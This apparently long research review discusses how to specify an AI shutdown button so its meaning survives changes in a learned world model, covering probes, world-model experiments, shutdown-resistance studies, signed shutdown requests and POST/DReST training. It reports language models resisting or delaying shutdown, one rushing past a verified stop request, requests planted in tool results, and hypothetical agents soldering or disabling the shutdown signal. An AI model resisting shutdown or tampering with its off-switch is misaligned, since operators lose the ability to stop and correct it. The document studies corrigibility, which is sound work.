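| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 90% | 62% |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 76% | 64% |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 84% | 42% |
| SigLIP | MAE | 88% | 50% |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 74% | 2% |
| MAE | SigLIP | 72% | 0% |

The maze results suggest that the halves are largely interchangeable, but the wall results depend on their order. MAE's own model is weaker at the wall task, and Li and colleagues think its first half doesn't supply information that the other models' later layers need. An adapter can translate information between formats but can't add information that the first half lacks.

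Engineers who replaced the front of a world model but kept the back, along with a shutdown rule that reads from it, would be relying on the same kind of compatibility. Testing the new model only in the maze would make them overconfident. The adapters also make the good results harder to interpret, because they are small non-linear networks trained for the purpose, and a flexible enough map can make almost any two things match, as work on the non-linear representation dilemma showed.

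### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Good predictions do not guarantee a particular representation either. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that two models can have nearly the same output distribution but very dissimilar representations, even if both are arbitrarily close to the best possible fit. The proof measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which de Blanc's method minimises. According to the paper, large models may still tend towards similar representations because of how they learn.

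In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions. To test whether it had learned Newton's mechanics, they then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should need only a few examples, because the force follows from the masses and the distance.

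The predicted forces were inaccurate. Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for the formula that best described them, and repeated the search on five samples of solar systems. The program found a different, physically meaningless formula each time. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that had direct access to the masses, positions and velocities.

Part of this test may be unfair. A planet's own mass barely affects its path around a much heavier sun, so the orbits may contain too little information to work out the full force. But that wouldn't explain why three of the five formulas leave out distance, since the network had the positions of both the planet and the sun.

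A second experiment used the board game Othello. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on lists of moves until about 90% or more of their preferred next moves were legal. To find out whether the networks thought in terms of board positions, they attached a random label, 0 or 1, to each position and trained the networks on a small number of labelled examples. They then asked two things:

- If two different games lead to the same position, does the network give them the same label?
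- If two games lead to different positions, does the network tend to label them differently across many such tests?

Compared with untrained networks, four of the five types improved on the first test, and the transformer stayed about the same. All five got worse on the second. Learning the game had made them more likely to treat different positions as the same, and the positions they confused were more often ones with the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to draw the board, it often drew one with pieces in the wrong places but the right set of legal moves, so it had kept as much information about the board as its original task required.

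The same could happen with a button. A network trained only to predict when the machine will stop can do so without distinguishing a quiet day from a day with a broken wire, a distinction the operator needs. The networks in these experiments were fairly small, and each had one narrow task. Representing the contact would be useful in many more ways for a system trained on text, video and engineering manuals. Still, the experiments make it unwise to infer from good predictions alone that such a system represents the contact.

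### Does a concept stay where researchers found it?

A designer who wants to know whether a network represents the contact can train a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activity. The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Run the network on many days and record the activations at one layer.
2. Label each day by going to look at the button.
3. Find a weighted sum of the activations that is high when the contact is closed and low when it is open.
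4. Check the result on days left out of the training.

The probe's weights define a *direction* in the network's activations. If the probe works, designers may use it to monitor the network, or attach a shutdown rule to the probe.

A probe can score well even if the direction it finds doesn't represent the contact. On days like those in the original table, a probe that tracked the register instead would be right 98% of the time, and one that always output "open" would be right 91% of the time. Vafa and colleagues also point out that if several descriptions of the world can all be recovered from a network's activity, a probe can't show which one the network uses.

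If a probe works at first and fails later, there are at least three possible reasons. The network may still represent the contact, but along another direction. Its concept of a press may have changed, for example to include false signals. Or the probe may have been tracking the register from the start, and failed only when a fault separated the register from the contact. Training a new probe could fix the first problem, but in the third case a new probe would fail in the same way unless its training data included faults.

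Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested probes for truth, mainly on Gemma 3 27B, an open language model from Google. They wrote yes-or-no questions with known answers, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and gave the model each question followed by "Yes" or "No". The probe learned to tell true answers from false ones using the model's activations as it processed the answer.

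To measure success, they subtracted the probe's score for the false answer from its score for the true one and added up the differences over all questions. A positive total, or margin, means the probe puts true answers on the "true" side, and a negative one means it puts them on the "false" side.

Lampinen and colleagues began with a conversation in which a user tells the model that it is opposite day, followed by a few reversed answers. The probe's margin became negative, meaning that it classified false answers as true. It may have been tracking the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. They therefore trained a better probe on examples with and without the opposite-day instruction, so that it had to rely on a feature that stayed the same when the expected answers were reversed.

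The better probe also failed. In one conversation, the model appears to discuss its own consciousness. In another, it makes increasingly strange claims about chakras, which are centres of spiritual energy in some traditions, and ends up calling itself a god. Over both conversations, the margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions about the topic became negative. The model's answers to the chakra questions also changed, from 78% correct with no conversation beforehand to none correct afterwards.

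Because the general questions still worked, the whole concept of truth can't have moved to a new direction. The opposite-day training also makes it less likely that the probe was tracking the expected answer, which is the most obvious alternative. Lampinen and colleagues favour an explanation based on role play. When two language models argued about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the model took each side. It changed much less after a science-fiction story that was clearly fiction. The probe may have found something closer to "what the current speaker would call true", which matches the truth on ordinary questions, much as the register normally matches the contact.

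The larger versions of Gemma were less stable. The effect was strongest in the 27-billion-parameter version, somewhat weaker in the 12-billion version and small in the 4-billion version. An alternative method that finds a direction without labelled answers was even less reliable, and sometimes failed on general questions after a long conversation.

The researchers also tried changing the model's behaviour by pushing its activations along a chosen direction. In some cases the same push had opposite effects at different points in a conversation. If an agent plans by supposing do(C = 1), and its designers implement that supposition as a fixed push along a "contact closed" direction, the push could later come to mean the opposite.

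Lampinen and colleagues used only a few conversations, several of them deliberately extreme, and did not establish how the changes happen. They also took most of their measurements after an answer had appeared, so those measurements can't show that the direction caused the answer. The model's weights stayed the same, so these experiments don't show how often a probe goes out of date after fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which change the weights.

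### What language models take a shutdown instruction to mean

People can give a language model a shutdown instruction in words, so no probe is needed. The shutdown experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, also tested how much the wording matters.

*Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade's original account, gives several increasingly forceful shutdown instructions. One is to "please allow yourself to be shut down" even if the task is unfinished. The next replaces "please" with "YOU MUST", and the strongest adds that this should take priority over any other instruction. Clearer wording reduced resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still resisted.

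Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning in the same set-up. The researchers concluded that the model resisted shutdown in a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main goal. Its resistance vanished when they stated in the prompt that complying with shutdown took priority. On this reading, the model had misjudged which instruction mattered more and was not trying to preserve itself.

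The explanation fits Gemini well, but not every model. Palisade's strongest wording also gave shutdown priority, and some models still resisted. The original request wasn't especially obscure, either. A pupil told to take a maths test, and to hand over her pen if anyone comes for it, would not normally think she should hide the pen.

Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, reports more than 100,000 trials. Resistance depended on both the wording of the shutdown instruction and where it appeared. Developers usually put standing rules in the *system prompt*, a text that comes before the user's messages and that models are meant to give more weight. The models were consistently less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. This surprised the researchers, and it is a problem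 for anyone planning to put a shutdown rule in the system prompt.

BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* describes a small, one-week replication that used Palisade's original, less strict measure of resistance and did not try other ways of shutting the model down. Its author thinks the most interesting open question is whether resistance would return under more pressure to finish the task, with DeepMind's clarification still in place.

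All these experiments varied how important the instruction was, how forcefully it was worded or where it appeared. The warning clearly said that the machine would be shut down, so the models never had to decide whether a shutdown request had occurred. A broken wire would correspond to an operator's message that reached the model in an unexpected form, and a false signal would correspond to a shutdown notice that nobody had sent. A model that obeyed every clearly stated request could still handle both cases badly.

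### How the results bear on the four questions

| Question about "pressed" | Most relevant results | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Do the agent's parts mean the same thing? | Networks agree on broad groupings, and often on more if they have the same kind of input | Whether they agree on one particular variable when a fault occurs |
| Does the agent mean what the operator means? | Vafa and colleagues' networks predicted well without the expected concepts, and clearer wording changed how models treated a shutdown instruction | What a model counts as a request when the signal is faulty |
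| Is the supposition the intended one? | Lampinen and colleagues found that the same push on a model's activations could have opposite effects | Whether an agent could plan reliably with such a push |
| Does the meaning survive learning? | Some translations and swapped parts worked well and others failed, and a probe for truth reversed within one conversation | What happens to a goal that depends on the variable |

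None of these experiments tests an agent whose model changes while its goal stays attached to an internal variable. Li and colleagues come closest, because their planner's target is the representation that the vision network gives to an image of the goal. But that network stays fixed, so the target keeps its meaning however much the predictor learns.

A small system would be enough for a direct test. Researchers could train an agent in a simulated room with a button, a wire and a register, and attach its shutdown rule to a probe for the contact. They could then let the agent's model keep learning as the wire became less reliable, and count how many presses still stopped the agent when the wire failed. All of those presses would stop it if the rule still tracked the contact, and none would if the rule had drifted to the register, although the agent would still stop for every press that reached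 the register.

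## Ways to specify the button so that its meaning holds

The simplest way to keep the meaning of a shutdown rule from shifting to the register is to define the rule in terms of the register from the start. Designers who find that too crude could give the agent a world model that people can read, have it ask when the possible meanings of "pressed" conflict, or train it so that less depends on the button.

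### Going by the signal

Under this rule, the machine stops if and only if the register reads "pressed" (R = 1). It therefore keeps running when the wire is broken, even if the button was pressed, and stops needlessly when the signal is false. In 1,000 days like those in the original table, it makes ten errors of each kind.

In return, the rule keeps its meaning when the model changes, because the inputs stay the same. Its meaning is harder to preserve when the hardware changes, and de Blanc lists the replacement of sensors among the problems his method leaves open. If engineers install a new computer, someone has to decide which of its registers the rule now refers to.

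Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau's *delusion box* thought experiment illustrates de Blanc's worry that an agent may manipulate its own signal. The box sits between an agent and the world and can replace the agent's inputs with any others. An agent whose goal concerns only its inputs has a strong incentive to use it. For a shutdown button, the box would only have to turn ones into zeros, so it could be as small as the drop of solder that held the two-part agent's register at zero.

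Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that *model-based utility functions* avoid this kind of self-delusion. Such a function scores the state of the world according to the agent's model, rather than the agent's inputs. An agent that cares about the contact (C) gains nothing by soldering the register, because its model still implies that people close the contact on 9% of days. This is a good answer to the delusion box, but the goal now depends on a variable in a learned model, so the designers have replaced the risk of tampering with the risk that this variable changes or disappears.

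### Signing the signal

A less drastic repair is to make the signal harder to fake. The operator can use a secret key to add a *digital signature* to each message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the message came from whoever holds the secret key.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested language models with such a check. They inserted a shutdown request partway through recordings of AI agents at work and asked a model to respond. The instructions identified the trusted operator by her key. The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it or ask for a signature check. Seven models faced six differently worded requests at ten points in each of 150 tasks or work sessions, for a total of 63,000 tests.

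With the check available, the models failed to comply with 0.8% of requests during bug-fixing tasks, 3.6% during command-line tasks and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. Biyani and colleagues had also run the two sets of benchmark tasks without signatures. They then planted one of the requests in files and query results that the models read while working, where the right response was to ignore it. The table gives the results for the command-line tasks without signatures.

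| Model | Failed to comply with a direct request | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

Ignoring a direct request is like missing a press because of a broken wire, and obeying a planted one is like stopping for a false signal. Most of the models that were good at avoiding one error were bad at avoiding the other, with DeepSeek a partial exception. The results may overstate how readily models obey planted requests, because those requests used the wording that models obeyed most readily when it arrived directly. The planted requests also had no signature to check, so the table shows the trade-off that signatures are meant to remove, but not whether they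 remove it.

Signing the button's message guards against false signals, since a stray voltage can't produce a valid signature. It doesn't help when the wire is broken, because the message never arrives. Designers could instead have the button send a signed "not pressed" message every minute and have the machine stop whenever one fails to arrive, so that a broken wire would stop the machine. But the wire fails on one in nine of the days with a press. If it fails as often on other days, the machine would stop needlessly on about 10% of days, so this design would need a better wire.

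A signature also proves only who sent a message. In the developer sessions, 61% of the failures to comply came after the model had confirmed that the signature was valid. One request to stop at once included a notice that the agent had used 95% of its token budget. Kimi K3 took this as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". The channel worked in that case, but the model still drew the wrong conclusion about what to do.

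### A world model that people can read

To write a rule that refers to the contact, designers need to find the contact in the agent's model. De Blanc observes that someone who writes a utility function by hand has to understand the ontology it refers to, which is likely if she designed the ontology and much less likely if the agent learned it.

Arbital therefore suggests *transparent priors*. The agent may consider only explanations written in a language that people know how to search, though the language should be rich enough to account for any observations. Arbital's example, which it calls unrealistic, is a *dynamic Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows show how variables influence one another from one moment to the next. A designer can search such a diagram for the cause of a register reading, but she wouldn't know where to look in an arbitrary program that predicts the same readings.

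Arbital describes several ways to find the right variable:

- **By description.** The designers write a program that searches the model for something that fits, such as a part with two states that a hand can move and that has a wire leading to the register. They can run the search again whenever the model changes.
- **By its effects.** They define "pressed" as the cause of certain labelled observations. A register reading alone is not enough for this, because its causes include the contact, the operator's wish and whatever prompted the wish. A camera helps, since the contact is the nearest cause that the image and the reading share.
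- **By inspection.** People look through the model and mark the variable, but they may have to do it again after every ontological shift.

De Blanc also expected a programmer to specify a family of possible ontologies and have the utility function translated into each before switching the agent on. Engineers could then check what "pressed" had come to mean in each ontology, but this would not protect them if the agent adopted one they had not thought to include.

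Suppose the search succeeds, and the machine stops whenever the contact is probably closed. If it has a camera on the contact, it stops when the contact closes even if the wire is broken, and it ignores false signals. If it has only the register, it stops on exactly the same days as a machine that goes by the signal, because a closed contact is likely only when the register reads "pressed". Finding the right variable doesn't give the machine evidence about it. But unlike a machine that goes by the signal, one that goes by the contact gains from a better wire or a camera, so it has reason to seek one.

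*Guaranteed safe AI*, a research programme that David Dalrymple and others set out in 2024, would build on models of this kind. It combines a world model, a formal statement of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves the system meets that statement in the model. The verifier might prove that the machine stops whenever C = 1. But the proof covers only the variable C in the model, and someone still has to establish that C represents the metal contact on the wall. A readable model at least lets engineers examine that link.

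Making the model readable makes its predictions worse. In the earlier example, damp weather raises the rate of false signals to 40%. The readable model has variables for the contact, the wire and the register, but none for the weather. If one day in ten is damp (the numbers are again invented), it treats a reading of "pressed" as 62% likely to mean a closed contact, whatever the weather. A model that included dampness would give 89% on dry days and 17% on damp ones.

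Training that rewards good predictions will therefore favour any way of representing the weather within the permitted variables. If the model has a little-used variable labelled "spring tension", that variable may end up recording dampness. The predictions improve and people still understand every variable's name, but "spring tension" no longer describes what its variable records. Arbital raises the more extreme possibility that the permitted network's only natural way to represent the environment is to simulate some other program. The real ontology is then inside that program, where nobody can read it, as happened with the classical-atom agent.

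Hibbard doubts that people will be able to understand future models. He compares a self-driving car of his time with an imaginary company's AI that learns about society by talking to everyone in it. Engineers designed most of the car's model of streets and traffic, and it contains only things a passenger already knows. Nobody could understand the company's model, so nobody could build in safeguards like the one that makes the car wait for a cyclist before turning right. Learned models have grown a great deal since 2015, and the worry looks better founded now.

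Specifying a button, though, doesn't require anyone to read the whole model. According to Arbital, the problem might be manageable if routine updates left some levels of the agent's model unchanged, or came with a definite relation between the old model and the new. The most promising version of this idea seems to be for designers to fix one small layer, containing the contact, the wire and the register, and let everything beneath it change. This works only if the agent has to use that layer when it plans. Otherwise the layer could show the button's state without affecting the agent's plans. Arbital reported no known formal theory of how an agent would reason with such a model.

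### Keeping several meanings and asking

An agent could also keep the wish (W), the contact (C) and the register (R) as possible meanings of "pressed", and act cautiously when they differ on whether the button was pressed. Stuart Armstrong uses the term *model splintering* for cases like this, in which the features that defined a goal no longer occur together in a new situation. He calls the task of extending the goal sensibly *concept extrapolation*. If several things in the model fit the description of what an agent should care about, Arbital recommends that the agent ask its programmers which one is meant instead of pursuing an average, especially when the candidates would lead to different actions.

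The table shows what this achieves under two simple policies over 1,000 days. Under the cautious policy, the machine stops if any of W, C and R is more likely than not to equal 1. Under the other, it follows the three variables when they agree and asks the operator when it can detect that they don't. A stop is unneeded if the operator didn't want it, and she is assumed to answer truthfully.

| Policy | What the agent sees | Stops | Unneeded stops | Missed presses | Questions |
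|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop if any probably holds | C and R | 100 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop if any probably holds | R only | 90 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Ask when they visibly disagree | C and R | 90 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Ask when they visibly disagree | R only | 90 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

With a camera on the contact, both policies work well, and the machine that asks makes no mistakes while asking one question every fifty days. If they have only the register, neither does better than a machine that follows the signal. When the register reads "unpressed", the chance that W or C equals 1 is only 1 in 91, so the cautious machine carries on, and the other detects no disagreement to ask about.

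Lowering the cautious machine's threshold so that it stops even on a reading of "unpressed" makes sense only if a missed press is more than 90 times as bad as an unneeded stop. The machine would then stop every day. It would be better to ask the operator every morning or to buy the camera.

Both policies cope fairly well with a change of model, because the agent can add new candidates without deleting the old ones. But false alarms accumulate as candidates are added. If an agent has twenty candidates, and each independently gives a false alarm on 1% of days, the cautious policy stops it needlessly on about 18% of days. Somebody therefore has to discard the poor candidates, which requires deciding what the button is for.

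Thorstad describes a related approach, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent treats a shutdown request as evidence. He argues that a request from a person is a credible sign that carrying on could end very badly, so an agent that understood this would often choose to stop. The agent doesn't need an exact definition of "pressed", but it obeys only as far as it trusts the evidence. On a damp day, a reading of "pressed" means there is only a 17% chance that the operator wants the machine off. If the agent considers both kinds of error equally bad, it will carry on, ignoring every genuine press in damp weather.

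Asking also raises a problem, because the agent has to know whom to ask. Arbital gives the example of an agent whose instructions describe programmers as things made of carbon atoms, but which then finds only quantum fields. The problem is more ordinary with the button, where "the operator's answer" could mean the text that reaches the computer, the keys someone typed, or what the operator really thinks. These differ in much the same way as R, C and W.

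Arbital suggests that an agent might identify its programmers by description, as the people who caused its code to exist, and that it should treat this as a fact about the past that its actions can't change. Otherwise, an agent that disliked an answer could arrange for somebody else to become the operator. But this condition also makes it harder to change operators legitimately, which is a problem because shutdown buttons usually outlast the people who install them.

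The commenter who thought an agent could relearn what a "programmer" is under new physics still considered this a serious objection after six months of discussion, and said that the philosopher Nick Bostrom seemed to have reached it independently. A more modest reply is that the answers needn't be perfect. If the line to the operator garbles one answer in a hundred, regardless of what is happening to the button, twenty questions produce a wrong answer about once in 5,000 days. Two imperfect channels do much better than one as long as their faults are independent, but the faults stop being independent if the agent has a reason to influence both channels.

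An agent may also fail to ask when it could. In the command-line tasks, Biyani and colleagues found that 39% of the responses that failed to comply called the request suspicious, yet few of these models used the signature check that would have resolved the suspicion. Designers who rely on the agent to ask questions have to train it to do so.

### Training an agent not to care how long it runs

All these methods try to make the agent understand the button. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training that would make this understanding less important. He also considers training an agent to dislike resisting shutdown, but notes that what counts as resisting depends on what people want. An agent that delays shutdown by manipulating its user is resisting, but one that delays it by satisfying her is not. Counting how long an agent runs is much simpler.

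A *trajectory* is roughly an agent's whole life, as a sequence of states and actions. Two trajectories have the same length if the agent shuts down after the same number of time steps in both. Thornley wants agents to have *preferences only between same-length trajectories*, or POST. Such an agent may prefer one five-hour trajectory to another, but has no preference between any five-hour trajectory and any six-hour one. He defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

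This might seem to imply that the agent would resist shutdown at random. Thornley replies that a competent agent in the real world is never certain how long it will run. Whatever it does, every length keeps some probability, so it chooses between *lotteries* over lengths. His argument then has three steps:

1. Given some further conditions, an agent with POST has preferences only between lotteries that leave the same lengths possible.
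2. A competent agent won't pay to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference between them. Someone who would be equally happy with any flavour of ice cream won't bribe the seller to rig the wheel that picks one.
3. The agent therefore never pays to make one length more likely than another. Thornley calls this condition *Neutrality*.

To apply this to the solder example with new numbers, suppose a reading of "pressed" cuts the machine's power. The machine makes 10 parts if it stops today and 20 if it runs until tomorrow, and there is currently a 9% chance that it will stop today. Soldering the register would cut this chance to 0.1% but use up time worth half a part. An agent that maximises expected output would solder the register, because this raises the expected output from 19.1 parts to 19.49. A neutral agent compares the results for each stopping time separately. Soldering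 leaves it with 9.5 parts instead of 10 if it stops today, and 19.5 instead of 20 if it stops tomorrow, so it leaves the register alone.

The neutral agent doesn't need a variable for "pressed" to behave this way. If there is a false signal, the power goes off and the agent does nothing to prevent it. If the wire is broken, the machine keeps running, but the operator can pull out the plug, and the agent won't use resources to stop her. It won't use resources to mend the wire either, since that would also shift probability between trajectory lengths. Thornley sets aside repairs and other parts of corrigibility to concentrate on shutdown. The two-part agent is better at maintaining the wire when both of its subagents take "pressed" to mean the contact, because it then has a reason to do so.

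Neutrality also gives no protection if interference helps with the work. Suppose the wire contains copper that would let the machine make one more part, whether it stops today or tomorrow. A neutral agent will take the copper. Thornley's proof applies only if, for every way of resisting shutdown, there is a way of allowing it that does at least as well at every trajectory length and better at one. That is a reasonable assumption about deliberate resistance, but agents could also disable buttons by accident while doing something useful.

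### How well the training works

The training method, called DReST, has an agent play many rounds in environments that look identical. The more often it has chosen a length, the less reward it gets for choosing that length again. It can't remember its earlier choices, so it does best by picking a length at random and then working as well as possible within it.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, first tried this on simple agents that collect coins on a grid. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended it to neural networks and language models. In an update of 7 October 2026, they reported that some of their earlier language-model results came partly from the order of the options in the prompts. They repeated the work with larger models and random ordering.

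On the grids, one button delays the end of the game. Agents with ordinary training always chose the same game length in a given grid, so they scored 0 for neutrality, where 1 means an even split between two lengths. DReST agents scored about 0.75. On grids they had not seen before, they also collected 74% of the coin value available for the length they chose, compared with 64% to 67% for the ordinary agents. The researchers hadn't expected this, and suspect that random choices helped keep the agents from memorising the training grids.

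The language models learned from prompts that offered a choice of shutdown times and of better or worse work. A harder test then measured whether they would accept lower scores to influence when they shut down. In one prompt, a model is writing a summary of a legal case, which will score 3 if the model shuts down early and 9 if it shuts down late. The model can write a script that makes late shutdown more likely, but the distraction would reduce these scores to 1 and 7. Writing the script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so a model that maximised its expected score would write it, and a neutral one would not. The table shows how often the models made this trade. In the last two columns, the expected gain from making it is small.

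| Model | Ordinary training | DReST | Small gain, ordinary training | Small gain, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

The training had an effect in every model. The effect doesn't seem to be noise, because randomness would push the figures towards 50% and two of them fell below it. But a neutral agent would never accept a lower score to influence shutdown, and even the best of these models still did so about two thirds of the time in the main test, far too often for an operator to rely on them. When influencing shutdown raised the score at one length without lowering it at any other, the DReST models did it in at least 95% of answers. The theory allows this, as it does in the copper wire example.

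Thorstad's main objection is that neutral agents give up too much. If a grid offers one coin in a short game and a thousand in a longer one, a neutral agent still chooses between the two lengths at random. He compares this agent to someone who refuses to pay her taxes because she reasons that she will be better off not having paid whether or not she goes to jail, overlooking that paying keeps her out of jail.

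Thornley answers an objection of this form by arguing that the reasoning is a mistake for the taxpayer because she would rather pay and be free than keep her money and be in jail. The neutral agent has no such preference about how long it runs, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. This defends the agent's consistency, but its owners still miss out on 999 coins. A better defence is that people usually decide how long a machine runs. An agent that won't spend a minute asking for an extra hour is a nuisance, but its operator can give it the hour anyway. How much output real neutral agents would lose is an open question that *Towards Shutdownable Agents* leaves to later experiments.

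The proposal also gives no guarantee about helpers. In the discussion of the October results, a defender conceded that a neutral agent would create other agents if this looked like a good move at every length. But the defender argued that the easiest helper to make is an exact copy, which would also be neutral, and that people would probably notice any helpers because a neutral agent won't give up anything to hide them.

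### What still counts as shutdown

Thornley's agents don't need to know what a press is, but their training depends on when a trajectory ends. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) observes that many decision problems represent shutdown as a state that leads only to itself, and *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) treats it as a state that the agent can't escape. This simplifies proofs, but real machines can be restarted after they shut down.

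Suppose a false signal stops the machine on Monday, and the operator restarts it on Tuesday with its memory intact. If only a permanent stop ends a trajectory, Monday's stop is a pause within one trajectory. A week with the pause and a week without it then have the same length, so the agent may prefer the week without it and use resources to keep the machine running on Monday. Training the agent to be neutral about permanent shutdown would not make it neutral about the off switch people use every day. Treating every pause as the end of a trajectory avoids this problem, but the designers then have to make sure the agent doesn't treat Tuesday's work as part of the trajectory that ended on Monday.

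In the experiments, either the rules of the game determined when a trajectory ended or the prompt stated it. Trainers can easily measure how many steps a machine has run, which is an advantage over a contact or a wish. A count of steps should also survive most changes in how an agent describes the world, but the agent's idea of its own end might not. If a later model represents the agent as a program with copies on many computers, cutting the power to one of them may no longer count as the agent's end.

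| Approach | What it takes as already grounded | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Go by the signal | Which register or message counts | A broken wire, a false signal, tampering or new hardware |
| Sign the signal | Who holds the key | A message that doesn't arrive, or an agent that checks it and misreads it |
| Use a readable world model | That each label matches what its variable tracks | Information hidden under the wrong label, or plans that bypass the readable part |
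| Keep several meanings and ask | Who the operator is and what counts as her answer | Disagreements the agent can't see, or influence over the answers |
| Remove preferences about length | What counts as shutdown and when a trajectory ends | Interference that helps the work, incomplete training, or pauses and copies |
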